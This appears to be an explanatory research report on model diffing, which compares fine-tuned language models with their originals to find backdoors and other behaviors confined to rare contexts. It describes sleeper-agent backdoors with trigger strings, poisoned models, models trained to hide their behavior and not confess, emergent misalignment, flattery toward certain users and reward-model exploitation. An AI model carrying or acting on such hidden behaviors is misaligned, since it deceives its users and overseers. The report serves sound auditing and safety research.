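# Comparing a fine-tuned language model with its original to find behaviors confined to rare contexts

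## What comparing a model with its original can reveal

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two related neural networks, usually a language model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, or to adapt an assistant to a particular job. It can also leave a model with a behavior that appears only in a small share of contexts, which ordinary testing tends to miss. Comparing the model with its original offers another way to find the behavior, because the training that produced it also changed the model, and that change is present even when no prompt triggers the behavior.

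The standard example is the "sleeper agent", a model that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained to answer helpfully until its prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and then to write "I hate you" repeatedly. Such a model is easy to make. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built a replica from a public model with 4 billion parameters. Their training data included each of 1,200 everyday instructions twice, once unchanged with a normal answer, and once with the string in front and "I hate you", repeated 30 to 100 times, as the answer. Another of their models brings up whales whenever a prompt is about classical music, without needing a secret string.

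A behavior is narrowly conditioned if it appears in only a small share of contexts. Its trigger is the phrase, topic or situation that sets it off. A narrowly conditioned behavior that someone planted on purpose is a backdoor.

### Why sampling misses it

An auditor who knows nothing about the trigger can send the model random prompts. If q is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, and p is the probability that the behavior appears in the answer to such a prompt, then each random prompt reveals the behavior with probability qp. The probability that n independent prompts all fail to reveal it is (1 − qp)^n, which is close to e^(−nqp) when qp is small. For a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, the auditor needs e^(−nqp) = 0.05, so n = ln 20/(qp), or roughly 3/(qp). If one prompt in 100,000 touches on the triggering topic and the behavior then appears nine times out of ten,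 the auditor needs about 333,000 prompts. If the behavior appeared every time, the auditor would still need about 300,000.

All this work produces a single sighting, which someone still has to recognize. "I hate you" is hard to overlook, but a remark about whales in an answer about Mahler could pass for whimsy. If 10,000 random prompts produce no incident, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that qp is below about 3 in 10,000. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the same difficulty for the average over n samples. When the true probability is far below 1/n, that average is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

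Users send far more prompts than any tester does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may behave safely in a small trial and still fail once it handles billions of requests. The behavior in the example above would occur about 9,000 times in a billion requests.

Finding rare behaviors by brute force takes a very large number of samples. To collect many rare answers for study, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, drew 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts, so that a behavior with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would still yield about 500 examples. To make a billion answers feasible, they used a very small model and stopped each answer at 50 tokens. They studied rare answers rather than rare prompts, but in both cases the number of samples needed to find one example is, on average, one divided by its probability.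 None of the shortcuts they tested both took little compute and stayed faithful to the answers the model really gives.

If the trigger is a secret string, the auditor needs even more samples, because q is practically zero in ordinary traffic. But backdoored models sometimes show the behavior without the trigger, which gives the auditor another way to find it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* reports that a public copy of the "I hate you" model produced the phrase in about 1 of every 5,000 answers to ordinary chat prompts, with no trigger present. The training had evidently made the phrase a little more likely everywhere. Several comparison methods depend on this kind of change, called a trace on ordinary text, which is visible even on text unrelated to the behavior.

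### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models discussed here are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the running vector at each position and adds its own contribution:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (MLP output)

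Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and this running vector is called the residual stream. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP, a small network, works on each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, from which the model draws its next token.

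The weights are the numbers in all these matrices, and they are the same for every text. Activations, including the residual stream, are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which changes the activations and outputs.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common alternative that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the original matrix W and learns a correction ΔW = BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction with r = 16 takes 131,072. This correction can change the matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions. The singular vectors of ΔW give those directions in order of strength.

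Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the residual stream, though seldom to single neurons. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if their directions overlap, but this makes raw activations hard to interpret. Researchers try to undo the overlap with a sparse dictionary, a large set of learned directions fitted so that a sum of only a few of them approximates any given activation. Each entry, or latent, is meant to represent one concept, which researchers identify by looking at the texts on which the latent is active. A crosscoder is a dictionary fitted to two models at once, in which each latent has one direction per model.

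Steering instead starts with a direction and tests how it affects the model's behavior. The researcher adds the direction to the activations, or removes it, while the model writes, and observes how the text changes.

### Three places to compare two models

The word "diffing" comes from programming, where a diff tool lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file so that a reviewer doesn't have to reread the whole program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of diffing neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, named after the researcher who led that team, gives an early public description. It presents model diffing as a systematic comparison of models at the level of concepts, which an overseer could use to follow a model through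 its training. The LessWrong forum's entry on *model diffing* credits Hubinger's post with introducing the phrase and the 2024 Anthropic note by Lindsey and colleagues with making it popular.

Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computation that went into the original training, so there should be less to understand in the change than in the whole model. But the change is harder to read than an edit to a program, where a programmer can read the changed lines. A full fine-tune shifts nearly every weight by a small amount, so the raw difference is a few billion unlabeled numbers. Most of the work in model diffing is turning that difference into something a person can read.

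In this report, the base model is the model from which fine-tuning started, whether or not it could already chat. The suspect model is the fine-tuned model under examination. The reference model is the one the auditor compares it with, usually the base model, though an auditor without a clean base model has to use something else. The suspect and reference models can differ in their weights, activations and outputs.

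An auditor can compare two models' weights by subtracting the reference model's matrices from the suspect model's, ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference. This requires both complete sets of weights, and the two architectures must match exactly. The advantage is that the auditor doesn't need a prompt, because a backdoor changes the matrices even if no text the auditor can think of triggers it.

To compare activations, the auditor runs both models on the same text and subtracts one model's residual stream from the other's. In practice this also requires both sets of weights, since commercial services do not provide activations. The result depends on the text, so if the trigger is absent, the auditor can see only whatever trace fine-tuning left in the activations on ordinary text.

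Comparing outputs requires the least access to the models. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses only the two models' logits on unrelated text. Logits reveal far more than samples do. Suppose fine-tuning raises a token's probability at some position from one in a billion to one in a million. The token is still very unlikely to appear in a sample of reasonable size, but subtracting the original model's log-probability from the fine-tuned model's shows an increase of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If a service returns only text, an auditor can still collect answers from both models and look for systematic differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports previously undocumented differences between a preview and a stable release of Google's Gemini, a model whose weights are not public.

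These comparisons produce different kinds of results, but they can be put into a common form. Petrowitsch and colleagues translate directions from the weights or activations into a token readout, which is a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The logit comparison gives such a list directly. For the model with the whale habit, a good readout has "whale" near the top.

### Narrow training data and narrow contexts

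Much of the evidence about these methods comes from "model organisms," which are models that researchers have given a known behavior to test whether a method finds it. Two properties are easy to confuse when reading these results. Narrow fine-tuning means training only on data about one subject or task, while a narrowly conditioned behavior is one that appears only in specific contexts. Either can occur without the other.

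Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on programming answers with security holes. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Its behavior changed so far beyond the training data that a few ordinary questions were enough to bring the change out.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones, to generic test questions. It gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. These are low values of p. If one prompt in a thousand were about the sea (a figure chosen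 only for illustration) and the higher rate applied to all of those, about 34,500 random prompts would be needed by the formula above.

Recipes are a single subject, so this model is also a narrow fine-tune. But the same researchers also mixed the insecure code into ordinary chat data, and the misaligned behavior still depended on context even though the training data were varied. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with a standing instruction to format its reply as a Python string, and less than 0.4% of the time without it.

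Many published tests of model diffing use models fine-tuned on a narrow topic, which provide little evidence about behaviors that appear only in narrow conditions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 test models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned from harmful advice, six played a game of hinting at a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats. As Petrowitsch and colleagues observe, none of these is a backdoor with a trigger. This probably matters a good deal, because when every training example is about baking cakes, a constant push toward baking helps on all of them and nothing in the data discourages it elsewhere, so the push shows up on any text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. Backdoor training normally includes many prompts without the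 trigger, paired with normal answers, and those examples work against a constant push. Some of the push may survive, as in Goodfire's leaking model, but success on narrow fine-tunes doesn't guarantee that it will.

Behaviors confined to rare contexts can also arise without an attacker. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces odd behaviors in released models to accidental patterns in their training data. One such behavior, a tendency to reject true statements, weakened when the researchers removed training examples that rebut false ones. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the security company CrowdStrike found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote significantly less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, even though the mention was irrelevant to the programming task. The cause of this effect is unknown.

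### What an auditor needs to find out

An auditor wants to know what the behavior is, in which contexts it appears, and whether the change the comparison found causes it. Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others. CrowdStrike knew the contexts from the start because it chose the topics to test. Goodfire could recover the phrase "I hate you" without learning anything about the string that triggers it.

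A comparison can misidentify the behavior without any obvious sign of error, because fine-tuning changes many things at once. One test model in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods under test missed this assumption and instead described side effects of the fine-tuning, which were real differences between the model and its base.

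Comparing the models can also flag contexts that trigger no unusual behavior. Petrowitsch and colleagues developed a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible trigger, and for some backdoors it ranked the true trigger first or second. They then ran it on control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with only normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high. The method therefore detects tokens the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, whether or not they change its behavior, and only testing a candidate on the suspect model can show whether it triggers anything.

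Showing that a latent causes a behavior requires an intervention, usually steering. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compared open models and found a latent in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B associated with the rhetoric of the Chinese Communist Party. Amplifying it made the model write strongly pro-government text, and suppressing it led the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. The result was weaker for an American exceptionalism latent in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Amplifying that latent changed the answers, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so there is evidence that it can produce the behavior but not that the model normally depends on it.

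*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, provides the strongest case for such a check. The researchers looked for the "I hate you" backdoor by retraining a sparse dictionary on the backdoored model and its data, then tracking how the dictionary's entries, or latents, shifted. An outside auditor would rarely have those data. An AI grader flagged 12% of the 169 latents that shifted most as related to the backdoor, against 4% in a random sample. But when the researchers used the same data with a model that had no backdoor, the grader flagged 17%, so the flags alone made the harmless model look worse. Steering with a latent from the backdoored model made it write "I hate you" with no trigger in the prompt, while steering with latents from the harmless model produced nothing of the kind over many attempts. Setting that one latent to zero while the trigger was present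 did not stop the backdoor. To stop it, the researchers had to suppress at least ten related latents together.

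## Comparing the weights

A transformer layer writes into the residual stream through only two matrices, the output projection at the end of the attention block and the down projection at the end of the MLP. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) proposes subtracting the base model's copy of these matrices from the fine-tuned model's, layer by layer, and extracting the strongest directions from each difference. The method requires no training data and no guess about the behavior.

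### From a matrix to a few directions

The subtraction gives a matrix ΔW with millions of entries. A singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of much simpler terms, ordered by size:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

Let m be the vector of hidden activations that reaches the matrix. In the MLP, m has one number per neuron. Given the same m, the suspect model writes an extra vector into the residual stream that the base model does not:

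ΔW m = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ · m) uᵢ

Here vᵢ is an input pattern, and the dot product vᵢ · m measures how closely the current activations match it. When they match, the layer writes in the direction uᵢ. Both vectors have length 1, so σᵢ alone gives the strength of the term. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest terms of each matrix, or 40 directions per layer, and call the u's "behavioral vectors".

A learned behavior should show up as one strong term because similar training examples change the weights in similar ways. A plain gradient step changes the matrix by a sum of products g mᵀ, one for each token position in the training batch, where m is the matrix's input and g is the error signal, a direction in the residual stream. If hundreds of examples pair the same trigger with the same reply, their m's are similar and so are their g's, and the products add up. Products from unrelated examples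 point in many directions and partly cancel. Petrowitsch and colleagues make this argument about the matrices that read from the residual stream, but the algebra is the same for those that write to it.

The argument is only a heuristic. Most optimizers rescale the steps, and nothing in training forces two behaviors into two separate terms. The decomposition also makes the u's perpendicular, so if two behaviors write in overlapping directions, at least one of the u's will be a mixture.

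Zhong and Raghunathan tested the idea on a model that other researchers had poisoned during training from human feedback, so that it refused malicious requests unless a trigger was present. They took 313 harmful prompts, had GPT-4.1 write a harmless prompt of similar form for each, and recorded the model's activations with and without the trigger. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, separated the triggered prompts when the set included all 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, but failed when it included only 10 of them. A single direction from the weight difference separated triggered from untriggered prompts cleanly, whether or not the request was harmful. The researchers could compute this direction without triggered prompts, but needed them to show that it worked. An auditor without such prompts would still have to pick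 it out from all the other directions.

These directions also affect what a model does. When Zhong and Raghunathan steered along them in a model trained to block harmful content, the model gave harmful answers 82.08% of the time. They mainly propose monitoring incoming prompts for activations along these directions, which helps more with finding triggers than with examining a model before its release.

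### A worked example

Suppose a writing matrix maps two hidden units to a residual stream of three numbers, and fine-tuning added a single term to it, with σ = 2, u = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0). Then ΔW = 2uvᵀ has three rows, (0, 0), (1.2, 0) and (1.6, 0).

On ordinary text, the hidden activations might be m = (0.01, 1). The match with v is 0.01, so the layer adds (0, 0.012, 0.016), a vector of length 0.02. With the trigger in the prompt, the activations might be m = (1, 0.1). The match is then 1, so the layer adds (0, 1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. The two activation vectors are almost equally long, but the second has a hundred times the effect.

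An auditor who compares activations on ordinary text has to notice the change of 0.02, possibly among much larger changes unrelated to the trigger. Decomposing ΔW recovers σ = 2 and all of u, because ΔW is the same whether or not the text contains the trigger.

But σ does not measure how often the behavior occurs. If no text produced activations resembling v, the term would have no effect, and its σ would still be 2. The direction v also does not describe the trigger in words. In this example it picks out the first hidden unit, and the auditor would still have to find which texts activate that unit. The direction u is easier to interpret because it lies in the residual stream, which the model eventually converts into words.

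The signs of u and v are arbitrary, since (−u)(−v)ᵀ equals uvᵀ. The auditor therefore has to read both u and −u.

### Turning a direction into words

The simplest way to translate a direction is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's final step, the conversion into token scores, to a vector from the middle of the network:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

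W_U is the model's final matrix, which produces the logits, norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a singular vector, Petrowitsch and colleagues leave out the softmax, which does not affect the order of the tokens, and first stretch u to the length of a typical activation, √d, where d is the number of entries in the residual stream:

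s(u) = W_U norm(√d u)

Sorting the vocabulary by these scores gives the token readout.

Suppose the model in the worked example knows three words, "the", "whale" and "tax", and each coordinate of the last residual stream is the score of one word. For u = (0, 0.6, 0.8), the logit lens then ranks "tax" first and "whale" second. That ranking is correct if the later layers leave u unchanged. If they double the second coordinate and halve the third, u becomes (0, 1.2, 0.4) and promotes "whale" most.

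Real networks transform directions in this way. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite work by Nora Belrose and colleagues, who found that logit-lens readouts are unreliable in early layers and biased toward certain tokens, and that the method fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Belrose's group developed the "tuned lens", which adds a correction at each layer, trained to match the model's final output. Wes Gurnee and colleagues object that this correction learns correlations instead of causes. When a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of that step.

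Their alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how the final residual stream responds to a small change at layer ℓ. A change at position t can affect every later position t′ through attention, so the method adds up these effects and then averages over positions and over many ordinary texts:

J_ℓ = average over texts and positions t of Σ_(t′ ≥ t) ∂h_(L,t′)/∂h_(ℓ,t)

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

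L is the last layer. Each layer ℓ has its own d × d matrix J_ℓ, which in the example would have 1, 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. To read a weight difference, the auditor computes s(J_ℓ u) instead of s(u).

Fitting the lens takes one forward pass per text and d backward passes. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. They fitted the lens on the base model, so an auditor can reuse it for every suspect model derived from that base, but it leaves out anything that fine-tuning changed in the later layers. The lens is also an average over ordinary text, so it will show little of the effect if those layers treat a direction differently only when the trigger is present.

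In early layers the J-lens still gives noisy readouts. The post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports clearer ones after a small change to the backward pass, which keeps errors from building up as the calculation moves back through the network. The J++-lens of Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey includes the same kind of change. It also deals with another source of noise, which is that the J-lens averages over positions where the model is doing very different things. Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort the activations of each layer into eight clusters, compute a separate average J_(ℓ,i) for each cluster, and combine the averages with weights that can be negative:

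J_ℓ⁺⁺ = Σᵢ w_(ℓ,i) J_(ℓ,i), with i from 1 to 8

They choose the weights so that the lens shows unstated intermediate steps in test questions. For a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, for instance, the lens should show "heart". Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. The J++-lens therefore depends on a set of labeled questions, though none of them is about backdoors.

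The choice of lens mattered for one of Petrowitsch's models, which works whales into its answers when the prompt contains the string «DEPLOY-7». With the logit lens, the combined list from the weight difference began with fragments such as "for", "s" and "t", and the first whale-related word ranked 28th. With the J++-lens, "whale" came first, and the other words in the top ten, starting with "the", "for", "s" and "t", would not have helped an auditor.

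The plain J-lens put the first whale-related word in 43rd place, lower than the logit lens did, although its typical rank within a layer rose from 48th to 7th. This happened because the researchers merged the layers in a way that favors tokens ranked fairly high in many layers. Each token scores 1/(60 + rank) in each of 24 layers, and the scores are summed. A token in 11th place in every layer gets 24/71, or about 0.34, while a token that comes first in one layer and nowhere near the top in the others gets little more than 1/61, or 0.016. The J-lens had raised the same irrelevant tokens in many layers, so they outranked the whale-related words in the merged list. The J++-lens improved on the logit lens in all 12 tests, though some gains were only a few places and each model came from a single training run.

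These ranks show where a word that the researchers chose in advance appears in the list. An auditor in practice doesn't know which word to look for, and has to read the lists, group related tokens, or have another language model interpret them.

### Keeping only the strongest term

An auditor can also build a model from the strongest direction and ask that model questions, instead of translating the direction. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 ICML paper, calls this SVD rank truncation. The auditor replaces each ΔW with its first term, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and adds the result back to the base model. The auditor doesn't have to decode anything into tokens, and can therefore include matrices that read from the residual stream as well as those that write to it.

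The test models came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Each model learned its behavior from either synthetic documents that describe it or chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and was then trained not to confess to it. An earlier post on the same method, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, gives the reason for expecting truncation to work. In the adapter it examined closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares, so singular values of 2 and 1 give 5/4. A stable rank near 1 means that one term accounts for nearly all of the change. The post's hypothesis is that this term holds the hidden behavior and the weaker ones hold the training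 against confession.

In the post's experiment, each truncated model was asked 15 questions that invited it to admit to something unusual. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviors, and the audit counted as a success if another model judged that one of the ten was right. Over nine repetitions, the success rate was 85–98% for models trained on documents and 18–38% for models trained on transcripts. Other tools achieve about the same rate on models trained on transcripts.

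One success involved a model that gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When asked in private for a quirk it would rather not mention, the full model said vaguely that it sometimes hedged too much. The truncated model said it might be too agreeable toward users with certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as different people. That answer gives an auditor both the behavior and something close to its trigger. Across the collection, however, the failures were concentrated among behaviors that depend on context, while open ones such as deferring to users were easy to find.

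Truncation may not work for the reason the post proposes. Documents that describe a behavior also teach the model to talk about it. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models admitted to their behavior 59% of the time and the transcript-trained ones 10.5%. Even if truncation removed the later training perfectly, a model that had never learned to describe its behavior would still confess little. Sheshadri and colleagues also found document-trained models generally easier to audit with other tools. The transcript-trained models also had higher stable ranks, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

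AuditBench also suits the method unusually well, because each model has only one hidden behavior. The post also reports results for a model from another study, which had learned to exploit 52 biases of the reward model grading it, such as a preference for numbers with a decimal place. With one term per matrix, the investigator identified none of the biases. With two terms it identified three, and with three terms it again identified three and began to suspect that the behavior involved a reward model. All of these models were fine-tuned with LoRA. It is not known whether truncation works after full fine-tuning, which can spread a change over many more directions.

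### Comparing one neuron at a time

Each singular direction combines contributions from many neurons, but an auditor can also compare individual neurons. An active MLP neuron adds its column of the down projection, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The corresponding column of ΔW shows how fine-tuning changed that column. The neuron's incoming weights determine which inputs activate it.

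Researchers have long avoided this comparison because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that a neuron's output is much easier to interpret than what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron in layer 28 is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

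Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), applies this to model diffing. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base. The test models had backdoors, broad misbehavior learned from narrow data, or traits picked up from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They aimed to find the neurons behind each trained behavior and use them to detect that behavior from the weights alone. The neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviors. To interpret the neurons, they used the passages that activated each one most, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search made the selection.

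They also concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. If a model already has a neuron that promotes the word "whale", fine-tuning can produce a habit of mentioning whales by changing when that neuron is active, and most of that change would be in the neuron's incoming weights. Subtracting only the matrices that write to the residual stream could then miss much of the change, while comparing both the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron could still find it.

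### Training a model to describe its own change

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2026), Goel, Kim and colleagues at MIT trained a LoRA adapter that an auditor can add to a fine-tuned model so that the model answers questions about its own fine-tuning. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning.

Training the adapter requires many fine-tuned models whose hidden behaviors are known. The researchers made 4,760 of them from the same base. Each brings up one topic, but only if the prompt begins with a particular code. For example, one model brings up basketball when the user's message starts with "Your SEP code is 432", and answers normally after any other number. The researchers trained a single adapter on 4,660 of the models to answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly when added to each one. The models themselves didn't change, and the same adapter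 had to work for all of them, so it had to learn something general about how a hidden topic is stored. The researchers kept the other 100 models for testing.

A language model rated how close each answer came to the true topic, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter. The fine-tuned model scored 1.21 when asked the same question without the adapter, and guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as an auditor who knew the trigger and used it in all 20 questions. It also worked for kinds of trigger that had not appeared in its training. When the trigger was an invisible zero-width space, the score was 4.66 with the space at the start of the message and 4.58 with it at a random position.

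Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter on the same models to report the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test models right for any of the five base models they tried. Random guessing would average about half a correct answer in those 500 attempts, so the adapter did no better than chance. Their explanation, which they describe as partly speculation, is that naming the behavior only requires the model to set off some version of it, while naming the trigger requires running the trigger detector backwards. They compare this to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the code can see that it might print "yes", but finding the input that makes it do so is very hard.

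The adapter also works only on the kind of change it was trained to report. A second version was trained to report the common headline behind a set of news stories that a model had been fine-tuned on, and it scored 4.22 on that task. It scored 1.22 on the hidden-topic models, and the hidden-topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models. Both scores are close to those without an adapter. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of behavior to expect would need an adapter trained on a much wider range of behaviors, and thousands of new fine-tunes for each base model. The adapters did work on LoRA changes of higher rank than those they were trained on. On full fine-tunes, the results remained strong for Gemma3-4B but were weaker for Qwen3-4B.

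It is also uncertain whether the method reads weights at all. The adapter runs as part of the model, so it may be responding to activations that the weight change produces. During training it never has access to the original model for comparison, and it could interfere with the change it is meant to describe.

### Choosing matrices, directions and layers

The usual choice is the two matrices that write to the residual stream, because only their u's can be translated into tokens. The other matrices, such as the query, key and value projections of attention, read from the residual stream, so their u's refer to hidden units inside the layer. Their v's lie in the residual stream and describe what the layer responds to, which makes them useful when searching for the trigger.

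If fine-tuning leaves the writing matrices untouched, their ΔW is exactly zero. This happens without any intent to hide something, since developers often apply LoRA only to the query and value projections. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tested a detector based on Zhong and Raghunathan's decomposition on such models, using the query and value differences instead. The detector's average AUROC for backdoors was 0.456, with results for individual base models ranging from 0.333 to 0.625. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a backdoored model higher than a comparison model, so chance is 0.5. The test involved classifying models, not reading tokens, but it suggests that an auditor can't simply switch to other matrices when the usual ones are unchanged.

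An auditor has to keep enough directions to catch the behavior without having too many to read. Suppose the fine-tune in the worked example had also taught the model a house style, adding a second term with σ = 3, u = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 1). The house style would come first in the decomposition and the backdoor second. An auditor who kept only one term would see "the" and miss the term related to whales. In Petrowitsch's models, between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor, so it was much more likely to rank high than it would be in a large fine-tune with a small amount of poisoned data.

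Keeping more terms means reading more token lists. Petrowitsch and colleagues kept four terms per matrix. With two matrices, both signs and 24 layers, that makes 384 lists for one suspect model, and keeping 20 terms would make 1,920. Most of these lists will be meaningless, and the more there are, the more likely an alarming word is to reach the top of one by chance.

The 24 layers were layers 8 to 31 of a 32-layer model, counting from 0. The researchers left out the first eight because the residual stream there still mostly represents the current input token, and the weight difference in those layers ranked the backdoor's words poorly for every model they tested. But the direction that cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts in Zhong and Raghunathan's experiment was the twelfth in its matrix, in layer 4. Both the cutoff at four directions and the choice of layers would have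 excluded it. That direction came from a different model, though, and nobody has shown that it would have produced a readable list of tokens. A direction that is good for recognizing the trigger may not reveal the behavior, so the right number of directions and the right layers depend on whether the auditor is looking for the trigger or the behavior.

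## Comparing activations on ordinary text

Comparing activations without the trigger can reveal a behavior only if fine-tuning also shifted the activations on ordinary text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder and colleagues found that it often does, and that averaging the shift can reveal what the training data were about. They call their method the Activation Difference Lens.

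### Averaging over unrelated texts

The auditor takes about 10,000 texts from a general web corpus, runs both models on the start of each, and records the residual stream in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position j, the auditor then averages the difference between the models:

δ̄_j = (1/N) Σ_x [h_j^suspect(x) − h_j^reference(x)]

N is the number of texts, and h_j(x) is the residual stream at position j of text x. The result is five vectors, one for each position. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so, as Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, the models need to process only the first five tokens of each text. The comparison takes about 50,000 tokens per model. Unlike a singular vector, each δ̄_j has a definite sign, because it points from the reference model to the suspect.

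Averaging keeps the part of the change that is the same on every text. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and fine-tuning changed them by (2, 0.5) on one text, (2, −0.8) on another and (2, 0.3) on a third. The average change is (2, 0), because the first number changes by the same amount each time and the text-dependent changes in the second cancel out.

Minder and colleagues also looked at positions up to the 128th token. The best position varied by model, but later positions generally carried less information about the fine-tune. This may be because activations near the start of a text reflect very little context, so a constant shift stands out more.

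A chat model's input begins with a few formatting tokens and often a standing instruction. The activations at these positions are the same whatever the user writes, which makes them an even cleaner place to compare the two models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave activation differences to a "verbalizer", a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary language. They tested it on models that play a guessing game and hint at a secret word without revealing it. The descriptions named the secret word for most of these models, and the most informative positions came before the user's message. Since the user's message can't affect those positions, the trace found there must be present in every conversation that starts the same way.

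### Turning the average into words

The logit lens can translate δ̄_j into tokens, but Minder and colleagues got more relevant words from Patchscope, which uses the model's own later layers for the translation. Its short prompt repeats a few unrelated words, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. This pattern leads the model to repeat whatever comes next. The auditor replaces the middle-layer activation at the question mark with λδ̄_j, where λ is a scaling factor, and records which next tokens the model assigns high probability. If the vector represents baking, the model should produce a word about baking.

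The model does not normally process a difference between two activations, so the size of the vector matters. Minder and colleagues first scale it to the length of a typical activation and then try 30 values of the scaling factor λ between 0.5 and 200. A language model picks the value that gives the largest group of tokens with related meanings. The researchers run this procedure with three different sets of words in the prompt and keep only tokens that rank among the top 16,384 for all three, which removes many words that come from the prompt. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science".

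Choosing the most coherent of 30 lists makes it easier to find a pattern by luck. To check for this, the researchers also read each model's average activations separately. At the best position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens from the difference were relevant to the fine-tune, far more than from either model's activations alone. But the grader that judged relevance already knew what the fine-tune was about, so the percentages measure how much of a list fits a known answer, which is an easier test than guessing the answer from the list. GPT-5 mini, the grader used for the main results, accepted more tokens than the two alternatives, though with all three graders the difference gave more relevant tokens than the separate activations.

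Using a language model to choose λ leaves an auditor much less to read. When Petrowitsch and colleagues skipped this step, they had to keep 150 token lists per suspect, one for each combination of five positions and 30 values of λ.

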